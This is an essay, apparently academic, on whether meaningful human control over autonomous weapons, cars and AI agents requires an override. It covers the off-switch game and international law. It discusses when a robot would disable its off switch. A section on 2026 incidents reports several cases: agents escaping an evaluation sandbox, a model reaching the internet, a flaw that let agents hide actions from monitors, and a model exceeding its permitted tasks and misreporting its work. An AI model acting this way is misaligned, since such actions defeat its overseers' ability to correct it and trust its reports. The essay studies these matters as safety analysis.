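States would have to agree internationally on any use of L3 or L4. The wording of the L4 exception has changed. Amoroso and Tamburrini's earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, applied the exception to weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them. A gun that protects a base by shooting at attackers would fit that wording but not the later one.

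They put little trust in an override by itself. A human depends on one only at L4, which they confine to a narrow class of weapons. They warn that ever faster weapons would reduce supervision to a formality, and that automation bias gets worse when a human can only override decisions a machine has already made. In most cases, they want a human to choose or approve the target before the attack.

Amoroso and Tamburrini even place some weapons at L1 without requiring any means of recall. An operator may fire several missiles at a particular line of enemy tanks and let the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. This is L1 in their classification because the human has chosen the targets. They consider a missile that searches an area for targets a borderline case and would not exempt it from the default. The munition that searches 25 km² of sea for twenty minutes would probably fail by that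 standard too, because no human chose the ship and an abort button would bring it only to L4, which they do not allow for an offensive weapon.

### Acceptable risk instead of someone to blame

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) think the debate has focused too much on blame. They deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do something impossible, so blame cannot be both fitting and impossible to assign. Sometimes the harm was simply an accident, and in other cases someone further back, such as a designer or regulator, is indirectly to blame.

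This argument depends on defining a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting. Matthias could reply that in his cases nobody had enough control to deserve blame, which is what troubles him. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would nearly agree, since they also think the real problem is a lack of control.

They call this problem a "control gap". It exists if an agent's control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who is dazzled by the sun. Both may crash, but only the drunk driver has exposed others to a risk they should not have to accept. He has a control gap even if he gets home safely. The acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a person, because people may forgive human weaknesses.

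Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a control gap:

- Make the machine a moral agent, if that is possible.
- Design it so that operators understand it and can intervene to prevent mistakes. They use "meaningful human control" for this arrangement.
- Surround it with safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage.
- Restrict where and how people may use it, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

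The first two increase the control that the machine has or imitates, and the last two reduce the control it needs. Only the second relies on an operator to intervene. A drone confined to empty farmland might therefore pose an acceptable risk even if nobody could override it.

Their use of the term allows someone to accept that meaningful human control includes the ability to intervene, by definition, and still deny that every acceptable machine needs meaningful human control. The constitutive claim would then be true, but it would not rule out the unstoppable munition. Ruling it out would also require showing that the other three methods leave too much risk. How much risk is too much remains a moral question, and identifying a control gap does not settle it.

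### When an override does more harm than good

Whether an override reduces risk depends on the human's mistakes as well as the machine's. A simple model shows how, though its numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a system errs in a fraction e of its actions, and each error causes a loss L. A human stops a fraction d of the errors before they do harm, but also wrongly stops a fraction f of the correct actions, at a cost of C each. The expected loss per action is

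without an override: e·L

with an override: e·(1 − d)·L + (1 − e)·f·C.

The override therefore lowers the expected loss when

e·d·L > (1 − e)·f·C.

The left side is the loss that the human prevents, and the right side is the loss that the human causes.

Let d = 0.6, f = 0.02, L = 100 and C = 10. If the system errs in 1% of its actions, the override reduces the expected loss from 1.00 to 0.60. If it errs in only 0.1%, the override increases the loss from 0.10 to 0.24. The human is no worse at the job in the second case, but has a tenth as many errors to catch and about as many correct actions to spoil. The two sides balance when the system errs about once in 300 actions. That figure moves a great deal when the other numbers change:

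| Change to the example | The override helps if the system errs more often than |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 300 |
| An error costs 10,000 instead of 100 | 1 in 30,000 |
| A wrongful stop costs 100 instead of 10 | 1 in 31 |
| The human catches 20% of errors instead of 60% | 1 in 101 |

Many offensive weapons resemble the second row, because a wrongful attack is a catastrophe, while an unnecessary abort may only waste a munition. The car in the fast lane is closer to the third row, and so is a rocket defence system if a needless veto lets a rocket through. The last row matters because people tend to miss rare events, so as a machine improves, its supervisor may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

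In practice nobody knows e exactly, and this uncertainty strengthens the case for an override. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a system errs in 0.1% of its actions, and a 10% chance that a hidden defect makes it err in 5%. The average error rate is 0.59%, which gives an expected loss of 0.59 without an override and 0.43 with one. The engineers should keep the override even though it will probably do more harm than good. If long experience shows that there is no defect, they can remove the override.

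Such experience takes time to gather. It would take about 900 independent, error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the break-even point of 1 in 300.

The model also includes each error separately. A munition that mistakes hospital ships for targets may attack several of them, and stopping it once would prevent all the later attacks, so the override is worth more than the formula implies. The override may be worth less for an agent like the one that turned students away, because its errors were visible only as a pattern.

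### The off-switch game

The error model assumes that the machine lets the human stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine when a machine would have an incentive to do so. They imagine a robot whose only aim is to benefit a human, but which is uncertain how good a possible action would be for her. It has three options:

1. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch.
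2. It can propose the action and wait, and she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits and she knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, which equals the expected loss she prevents (0.2 × 20).

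Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse for the robot than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad for her. Waiting helps because her decision to press the switch is evidence that the action is bad. A power cut caused by lightning also stops the robot, but it isn't evidence that the action is bad, so the robot gains nothing by remaining exposed to it.

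The gain depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot is certain that its action is worth +10, waiting for a perfectly rational human is also worth +10, so it gains nothing. If it is certain but expects the human to press the switch by mistake occasionally, it does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

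With the first set of numbers, suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability m, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 8 − 12m, which is more than 4 if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. This is the same trade-off as in the error model, but from the robot's side, because the human must be more reliable for a more confident robot to benefit from waiting.

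The switch is still useful to the human if the robot is certain but wrong. Suppose the robot is certain that an action is worth +10, but one such action in five is actually worth −20. It expects no gain from waiting for her, and if it expects her to make even occasional mistakes, it will disable the switch. She then gets 4 on average, instead of the 8 she could get by stopping the harmful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew exactly what she wanted might lack some fact that she has. For example, a munition that perfectly represented its commander's aims would still need to be told about a ceasefire.

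Designers cannot solve the problem by making machines unsure of everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing actions, and the loss was larger when it had more options.

The game is also much simpler than real supervision. It consists of one decision, waiting carries no penalty, and the robot can learn more only from the human's choice. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Because the robot in the game asks before it acts, the human is in the loop, and the result supports approval in advance more directly than the ability to stop a machine that is already running.

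### Stopping AI agents in 2026

Events at OpenAI in 2026 support the premise that some failures come to light only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access, then restored some of it after writing new evaluations, starting to monitor whole sequences of actions and giving users more control.

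Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a separate incident in which agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to another company's systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI temporarily paused some training over the summer because of safety and security concerns.

In September, a research model that OpenAI was training reached the internet from an environment meant to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and some other uses of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after strengthening its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier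 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

This override ended the run, but it could only have prevented harm that took more than an hour. Harm that took ten minutes would have been complete even before the alarm. In an August statement, OpenAI called for safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". People would have to set up such safeguards beforehand to run automatically.

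Monitoring can also fail if the monitored system is able to evade it. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. In the error model, d therefore depends on the agent as well as the supervisor's skill, because a capable agent may be able to lower it.

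Also in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Both faults would weaken a user's override. If the agent does not ask, the user may not realise there is a decision to make, and if its report is wrong, the user has no good basis for making one. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model was comparable to a commander's decision not to launch, rather than an override.

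OpenAI writes that it wants agents that people can correct because the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that OpenAI finds it hard to combine this with keeping the model within its permitted scope. The off-switch game suggests one reason for the difficulty. Training that strongly rewards finishing may produce an agent that behaves as if it were certain that the user wants the task finished, and so treats a missing permission as just another obstacle.

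Help Net Security reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. Like the figures on interruptions of Claude Code, this figure does not show how often people prevented harm.

The incidents show that an override can be useful, but not how often overrides work, because the public learns only of failures that somebody noticed. They also show that other remedies are possible. After the September incident, OpenAI barred internet access before it resumed training. This is what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a safety barrier, and it protects people even if nobody is watching.

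### A means of control or a part of it

The instrumental claim is well supported when a system's error rate is uncertain, its errors are grave and irreversible, and people can stop it in time without doing much damage. The munition that searches for three days probably meets these conditions, if its commander has a communication link and can see enough to use it. The claim is weak for a well-tested system that acts faster than people can, or for one that is dangerous to interrupt.

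An override that reduces risk is necessary only if no other measure, such as a shorter mission or a physical barrier, would make the risk acceptable. Advocates of human control often conclude that an override is required because it would help, without considering the alternatives.

These considerations give little support to the constitutive claim. If an override is valuable because it protects against error, there is reason to remove it when it causes more harm than it prevents, as in the example with an error rate of 0.1%. A defender might reply that control must not depend on luck, and that a commander who only hopes that the munition works is not in control. But good evidence about the munition, or a range too short for it to reach anyone else, would also make the commander less dependent on luck, as an override does.

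None of this refutes the constitutive claim. Its defenders can say that removing a harmful override makes people safer but leaves them with less control. They then have to justify keeping that control even when more people die as a result, and they need a reason other than safety, such as human dignity or the authority of the person who gives the orders.

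## Whose decision counts: authority, dignity and refusal of human orders

Some people would keep an override even where it does more harm than good, because they think certain decisions belong to a human even if the human decides badly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe two scenarios in which a car overrules the people in it, one much easier to accept than the other.

### Lucy and John

Lucy is driving home on a winter night in dense fog. Her car has an autopilot, but she is a little afraid of technology and prefers to drive herself. She hears a beep, and the car cuts the engine and swerves gently around a smoking wreck on the road. Lucy then slows down and pulls over in a safe spot to see what has happened.

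John lives near Lucy and comes the same way at about the same time. He has worked very late and is listening to jazz while the autopilot drives. After steering around the wreck, the car slows down and starts to pull over. John knows he ought to stop and offer help, but he doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The dashboard warns him that an emergency procedure is about to begin. Within seconds the wheel spins freely and the pedals do nothing. The car stops at the roadside with its hazard lights on and places an emergency call. A voice tells him to put on his safety vest, get out and help, and he does.

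Both cars follow the algorithm that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest, which gives broader, more distal reasons priority over narrower ones. Lucy's intention to drive straight on conflicted with her own plan to get home safely. John also planned to get home, but his car put the legal duty to rescue above that plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio claim only that cars should respond to some reasons of people other than the driver, and accept that reasonable people may disagree about which ones. They do not urge carmakers to build John's car.

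Lucy would presumably be grateful once she learned about the wreck, because the car corrected her false belief about the road. John already knew about the wreck. He began to grasp how serious the situation was before he got out, so he might have changed his mind on his own, but the car did not leave him the choice.

### Who controls John's car

John does not control the car at the roadside. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account, it can still be under meaningful human control, because a company, a society or a state can have such control if the car serves its reasons. The legislators who made rescue compulsory seem the best candidates. Some of them may have died since they passed the law. None of them knows that John's car has stopped, and none could make it drive on, so if they control it, they do so without being able to intervene.

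A police officer who waved John to the roadside would also be enforcing society's reasons against his will. But if John's daughter were having an asthma attack in the back seat, he could explain this and the officer could let him go. The legislators would surely want that exception. A car that cannot detect the girl's condition responds to neither their reasons nor John's, and nobody present can correct it.

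A working accelerator would let John take his daughter to hospital, but it would also let him drive past because he was tired. The car could let him continue after he gave a reason, and record the reason for a court to judge. Laws on rescue normally work similarly, by punishing people who drive past rather than physically preventing them from doing so. But punishing John later would not help someone bleeding to death in the wreck.

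### What moves people and what counts in favour

Whether the car should have obeyed John depends partly on which reasons it ought to track. Baum and colleagues distinguish between motivating and normative reasons, a distinction Veluwenkamp applied to tracking in 2022. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, and on one influential view it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone.

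In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it does not rain, she had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. The distinction between motivating and normative reasons differs from the one between proximal and distal reasons, since people can be mistaken about a single turn of the wheel or about a plan for their whole career.

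Several writers on meaningful human control had described tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, because the tracking condition owes much of its appeal to theories of individual responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's. Those theories are supposed to explain why someone with an irresistible addiction lacks control. The addict responds to her motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will produce it. But she cannot respond to normative reasons against taking it, such as the better life she would have without it. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would be in control. Veluwenkamp concludes that a system must track normative reasons.

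On this reading, Lucy's car was right to swerve. She wanted to drive straight on because she believed the lane was clear, but the wreck was a reason not to. John's car also tracked a normative reason, one he recognised. This seems to leave little room for an override, because pressing a pedal mainly shows what motivates the driver. The car would have reason to obey only when the driver was likely to have information it lacked, which is the instrumental argument again.

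But a person's decision can itself be a normative reason. If a competent adult refuses an operation, the surgeon has a strong reason not to operate, even if the operation would do her good. Her refusal counts because the decision is hers, not because she knows more about medicine. A passenger's decision to take the slow road along the coast is likewise a reason for the car to take it. A system that tracks normative reasons may therefore have to obey people in matters that are theirs to decide, including when they change their minds partway through.

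This argument for an override does not depend on error rates, but it supports the claim that people are owed an override, not that an override is part of what control is. It also covers only decisions that belong to the person. John has a weak claim, because whether an injured stranger gets help is not for him alone to settle. A commander's authority over an attack comes from her office, which exists for a public purpose, so it does not protect her mistakes in the way that a patient's authority over his own body protects his. The argument is stronger for a government's decision to stop fighting. A munition that continued its attack because its software rated the ceasefire a mistake would take over a decision that belongs to the government, even if the software was right.

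### Whose reasons a system tracks

If tracking concerns normative reasons, it becomes harder to say whose control a system is under. Some reasons, which philosophers call agent-relative, belong to particular people. A man has a reason to visit his mother because she is his mother, and a stranger does not share it. If the only reason for the visit were the happiness it would produce, anyone able to produce that happiness would have the same reason, and it would be agent-neutral. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

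Veluwenkamp worries that we cannot tell who controls a system from its response to agent-neutral reasons. Someone injured in the wreck gives John, the car's designers, the legislators and any passer-by the same reason to help. Veluwenkamp imagines a theory on which a system is under meaningful human control if and only if it always minimises casualties. If such a system killed someone unjustly, we could not use the theory to identify who was responsible, even though that question prompted much of the demand for control.

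He sees three solutions. One is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which means rejecting a popular family of moral theories. Another is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then theories of individual responsibility no longer support the tracking condition. The third, which he prefers, is to use tracking only to determine whether a system responds to the right reasons, and tracing to determine who is responsible. In John's case, the responsible person might be an engineer who understood what the car would do and knew that she would be accountable for it.

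Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles show whose reasons a system tracks. The research leader in their example has to protect unpublished manuscripts as a member of her institution and make time for students as their supervisor. The reasons for confidentiality may ultimately hold for everyone, but the AI agent's instructions include it because of her position, so the agent tracks her reasons. They accept that this answer applies only where someone has such a role.

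The reply is convincing for the research leader, who writes the instructions, inspects the results and can revise them, but less so for John. If the law requires whoever drives past an accident to help, then the car tracks a reason that is John's because he is a driver, even though it has locked him out. A reason can therefore belong to someone because of their role without that person having any say in what happens.

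Roles can also conflict. Baum and colleagues mention a student who urgently needs the leader's time on a day when the leader's funder expects a piece of work, so two of the leader's roles make competing claims on her. An agent that put the funder first despite the leader's protest would be acting on one of her reasons, but few people would say that she was in control of it.

### At the mercy of a benevolent power

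In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a power over people can be objectionable even if it never harms them. He develops a "republican" idea of freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. Isaiah Berlin had compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will, so people can walk through only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this power "standby" control and says that a person subject to it is dominated. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes.

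*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) discusses Robert Sparrow's use of this idea against superintelligent AI. Sparrow argues that such an AI would dominate people even if it was friendly and asked them what they wanted. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but he doubts anyone could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would live like the pets of a kind owner. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that existing AI already dominates its users.

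Luck replies that the same argument would give people a reason to want God not to exist, however good God was. He thinks people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could stop them for the right reasons. He imagines future humans, corrupted by luxury, who plan to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A friendly AI that could not act against human interests would have to let them. Luck prefers an AI that could act against those interests and would step in. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that children cannot get adequate care unless their parents have some power to dominate them.

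These cases show that it can be right to stop people who do not want to be stopped. They give less support to granting an AI power that nobody can check, because nobody could correct the AI if it misjudged the aliens. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

Others hold the "pure negative" view of freedom that Moen discusses, on which people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them from doing it. On this view, John is unfree at the roadside, but a passenger whose car could lock the wheel and never does has lost no freedom.

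Even on Pettit's view, the argument supports an override less directly than it may seem. He holds that only another agent, such as a person or an organisation, can dominate someone. A snowdrift that blocks a road limits what people can do but does not dominate them. A car with a fixed program may likewise limit its passenger without dominating them. If so, the passenger has more to fear from a manufacturer or ministry that can change the program overnight.

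Pettit also does not require that people be able to intervene at every moment. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes Pettit's example of a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and has the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend can refuse him a drink tonight without dominating him, because the man set the terms, as Ulysses did with his crew. If John could have switched off the rescue function a day earlier, his car would not dominate him either. If the law requires the function, Pettit would ask whether John has an equal share with other citizens in controlling the government, since elections, like a working pedal, are a check on the car's power over him.

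The argument also gives the commander little claim to an abort button. The munition threatens the crews of the ships in its search area, and the button would still leave them at her mercy, because she alone would decide whether to press it. To be free from her domination, they would need a check on her that did not depend on her goodwill.

### Who holds the switch

An override protects some people by giving others power over them. An operator who can stop any car in a city might save a pedestrian, but could also strand a political opponent on the motorway. If the operator can also steer the cars, they could take passengers somewhere they never agreed to go.

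Requiring several people to act together limits this power, but makes it harder to stop the cars in an emergency. Suppose three officials each hold a key to the switch. Each has a 1% chance of being willing to misuse it in a given year and a 90% chance of being available in time in an emergency, all independently. If one key is enough, someone can stop the cars in 99.9% of emergencies, but there is about a 3% chance each year that at least one official is willing to misuse the switch. Requiring two keys reduces the chance that enough officials are willing to misuse it to about 0.03%, but they can then stop the cars in only 97.2% of emergencies.

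Simpson's argument implies that such safeguards reduce the risk of abuse without ending domination as Pettit understands it. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none is strong enough to do so alone. Even if all three are benevolent, the slave does as he wants only because they let him. Pettit holds that this kind of power makes a person unfree, however unlikely its holders are to use it. Simpson applies this to politics, arguing that citizens who can resist their government by acting together can also dominate any one citizen among them.

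One could reply that domination can exist only between two wills, so no master dominates the slave as long as each would need the help of an unwilling partner. Simpson rejects this. If he is right, people will depend on someone's decency whoever controls the override. To justify an override on these grounds, its advocates would have to show that people are less exposed to the power of others with it than without it.

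### Deciding to kill

The dignity argument applies mainly to killing. According to this argument, the decision to kill someone should be a human's own when it is made, so a human must consider whether this person should die and be free to decide against it. Amoroso and Tamburrini express a similar concern when they describe the human as a "moral agency enactor", a role separate from that of fail-safe.

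An obvious objection is that the commander who decided to launch is also human. A torpedo may take several minutes to reach a ship, but the delay does not make the captain's decision to sink the ship any less human. Artillery crews often do not know whom their shells will hit, yet few people think every shell violates human dignity.

A defender can answer that the decision must concern the people it kills. The captain chose that particular ship, whereas the commander of the three-day mission chose only a type of ship and may be asleep when the munition finds one. This difference is plausible, but it makes what the human decides matter more than when they decide it. Dignity would then require a human to approve each target, and a munition that nobody could recall after that approval would meet the requirement.

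Mercy might be a better reason for an override. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy may also choose not to, perhaps because the man is crying, or for no reason the soldier could give. No rule requires this, so a munition that followed the rules perfectly might never do it. If people should be able to show mercy until the last moment, they need a way to stop the weapon. But soldiers with that freedom can also kill people they should spare, especially when they are angry or afraid.

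A human decision may also involve very little judgment. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that AI-supported weapons restrict their operators' moral agency even when a human makes the final choice. She describes ATLAS, a system intended to let US Army ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than is possible manually. It gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, and the army stresses that the system cannot pull the trigger. Schwarz thinks such systems are not neutral tools, because their speed and presentation of information shape what the operator considers. If so, choosing from the list may not satisfy the dignity argument, and giving the operator more time to think might help more than an abort button.

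The people at risk may also care more about surviving than about who decides. Suppose human operators wrongly killed 20 civilians in a campaign in which autonomous munitions would have killed five. It would be hard to tell the families of the other 15 that human decisions had respected their relatives' dignity. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that some limits hold even when breaking them would save lives. For example, most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with his organs. But that rule protects the patient from being killed, while a rule that only humans may decide to kill could increase the civilians' risk of death. The dignity argument is more persuasive when the machine's advantage is small or unproven, because requiring a human decision then leads to few additional deaths, if any.

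## What law and military policy require

Rule-makers have to decide whether somebody must be able to stop an autonomous system, even while philosophers still disagree about what control is. The exact wording matters because a torpedo can satisfy a rule that requires human judgment over an attack, but not one that requires a means of recall.

### What advocates of human control ask for

Among early proposals for weapons, the 2016 paper by Roff and Moyes comes close to requiring an override. It calls for timely intervention but allows another machine to intervene. It also states that if a user's goal changes, because of new circumstances or a change of intent, human control requires the system to follow the new goal. A munition that cannot receive news of a ceasefire would not meet this requirement.

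Under their stricter demand, an autonomous weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order, and a human must judge the legality of each attack at the tactical level, the lowest level of command, so a general's order for a whole campaign is not enough. Roff and Moyes infer this from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that obliges the people who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions for civilians. But they concede that the law does not specify how long an attack may last or how far apart its targets may be. If three days over 10,000 km² could be a single attack, the commander of the long mission would have to decide only once. They want the requirement of human control to prevent armies from defining an attack this broadly.

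The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recommended in May 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed a combination of limits on the type of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, such as allowing them only in places without civilians. The combination also included requirements that ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". The ICRC therefore asks for an override in addition to advance limits, but because it presents them as parts of a combination, it is unclear whether it would reject a weapon with extremely tight limits and no override.

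The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding a ban on targeting people and a rule confining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon launched while the bus is carrying soldiers might strike it after it has stopped being a lawful target. The ICRC would deal with such changes during operation by narrowing the permitted targets, so that nobody has to monitor the target after launch.

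### The Pentagon's directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This central requirement does not use the word "control". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It calls autonomous weapons that an operator can override operator-supervised, and it does not ban those that an operator cannot override.

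Several passages do concern stopping:

- The interface must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions.
- A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.
- Weapons that use AI must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, one of which asks for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

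The principle on AI comes closest to requiring an override. The interface rule does not specify that operators must be able to deactivate a weapon after launch, and the rule on time and area lets the machine stop itself.

An override also affects how much approval a weapon needs. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Weapons are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them, they defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, and they fire only at objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for weapons with an abort button is similarly narrow, but the directive also lets senior officials approve other autonomous weapons.

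A new version may follow. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that ordered an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on a Washington Post article. The government had not published the update by late September.

### Whether the law of war requires intervention

No treaty on the law of war mentions autonomous weapons, and the law contains little about how people must control any weapon. The legal scholar Tim McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, nonetheless infers a requirement from it. His argument, which he published at length in 2022, can be put in four steps:

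1. The law places its duties on people. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must take precautions, and those who carry it out must take constant care to spare civilians.
2. These people must keep the practical ability to meet their duties when they use an autonomous weapon.
3. This ability depends on enough information about the attack and the weapon, and on enough ability to affect what the weapon does as circumstances change.
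4. Therefore, the law requires that much capacity for human intervention.

The duty to cancel an attack gives the third step its best support. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, people must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Suppose a commander launches a munition at a radar and then sees a school bus stop beside it. If she cannot recall the munition, she has a legally recognised reason to stop the attack but no way to stop it.

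McFarland does not derive one fixed level of intervention from this. He points out that people tolerate missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines that lie unsupervised for a long time. Autonomous weapons may reduce the need for intervention without making an unlawful result more likely. He therefore suggests treating the requirement as risk management, in which the responsible person has to watch for and respond to developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation. The risks he considers special to autonomous weapons include software that fails in conditions its developers did not provide for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can interrupt. On this approach, the munition that searches an almost empty patch of sea for twenty minutes might not need an override, but the one that searches for three days probably would.

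On the opposing view, the law prescribes results and leaves the form of control to the armed forces. Roorda's claim that the effect of a decision to attack must comply with the law fits this view. Türkiye took a related position in Geneva in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, which is not an official record, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond the existing law of war. She added that they should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. McFarland could accept this last point, because he asks for enough ability to intervene, which is less than constant control.

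Defenders of the contrary view can also answer the school bus example. In the ICRC's study of customary law, the duty is to do everything *feasible* to cancel the attack. A gunner who notices the bus after firing does not break the law by failing to recall the shell, which is impossible. On this reading, the duty would apply only to attacks that somebody can still cancel.

Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, so an army does not necessarily escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can recall. If a commander has a second munition that would do the same job and can be recalled, she may have to use that one. The legal reason for having an override is then instrumental: it is a precaution, and whether she needs it depends on the circumstances. This also seems to me the more defensible reading of McFarland's conclusion, given the exceptions he allows.

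The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines limits how long mines and torpedoes can stay dangerous once no one can stop them. It forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them", and it forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

### The phrase negotiated in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. An expert group of its member states has been working on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

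The phrase lets states agree without deciding whether anyone must be able to intervene. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair asked during consultations in 2025 whether the phrase acknowledges that people can sometimes exercise control more indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. Someone who answers yes can accept the munition with good limits, while someone who answers no can use the same phrase to demand a way to abort.

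The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Such a system combines weapons and technological components and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The definition depends on what a system can do, so adding an override does not take a weapon outside it. A ship's gun that can fire on its own while a sailor stands by with an abort button has the same capability as a munition that nobody can recall. Who chose the targets matters more. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explains that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A system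 that picks its targets from a whole class remains within the definition. The definition would therefore apparently cover a munition that searches for any warship, but not missiles fired at one line of tanks.

The definition may also cover loose networks. EJIL: Talk! describes a network in which one sensor finds a target, another component validates it and a third attacks, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Such a network complicates the demand for an override, because an operator who switches off one launcher may stop only that launcher while the network passes the target to another.

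According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. States had trouble agreeing on the details. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) includes a transcript showing that the chair moved the paragraphs that included the human role to an informal evening meeting the day before adoption. The ICRC had praised the July draft for listing specific measures to put judgement and control into practice. Türkiye said it understood one of these provisions to permit autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. This reading is close to Wood's idea that humans should set the policy and leave the firing to the weapon.

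Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text, and that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which also relies on The Washington Post, adds that American and Russian diplomats deleted a provision for a human to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike.

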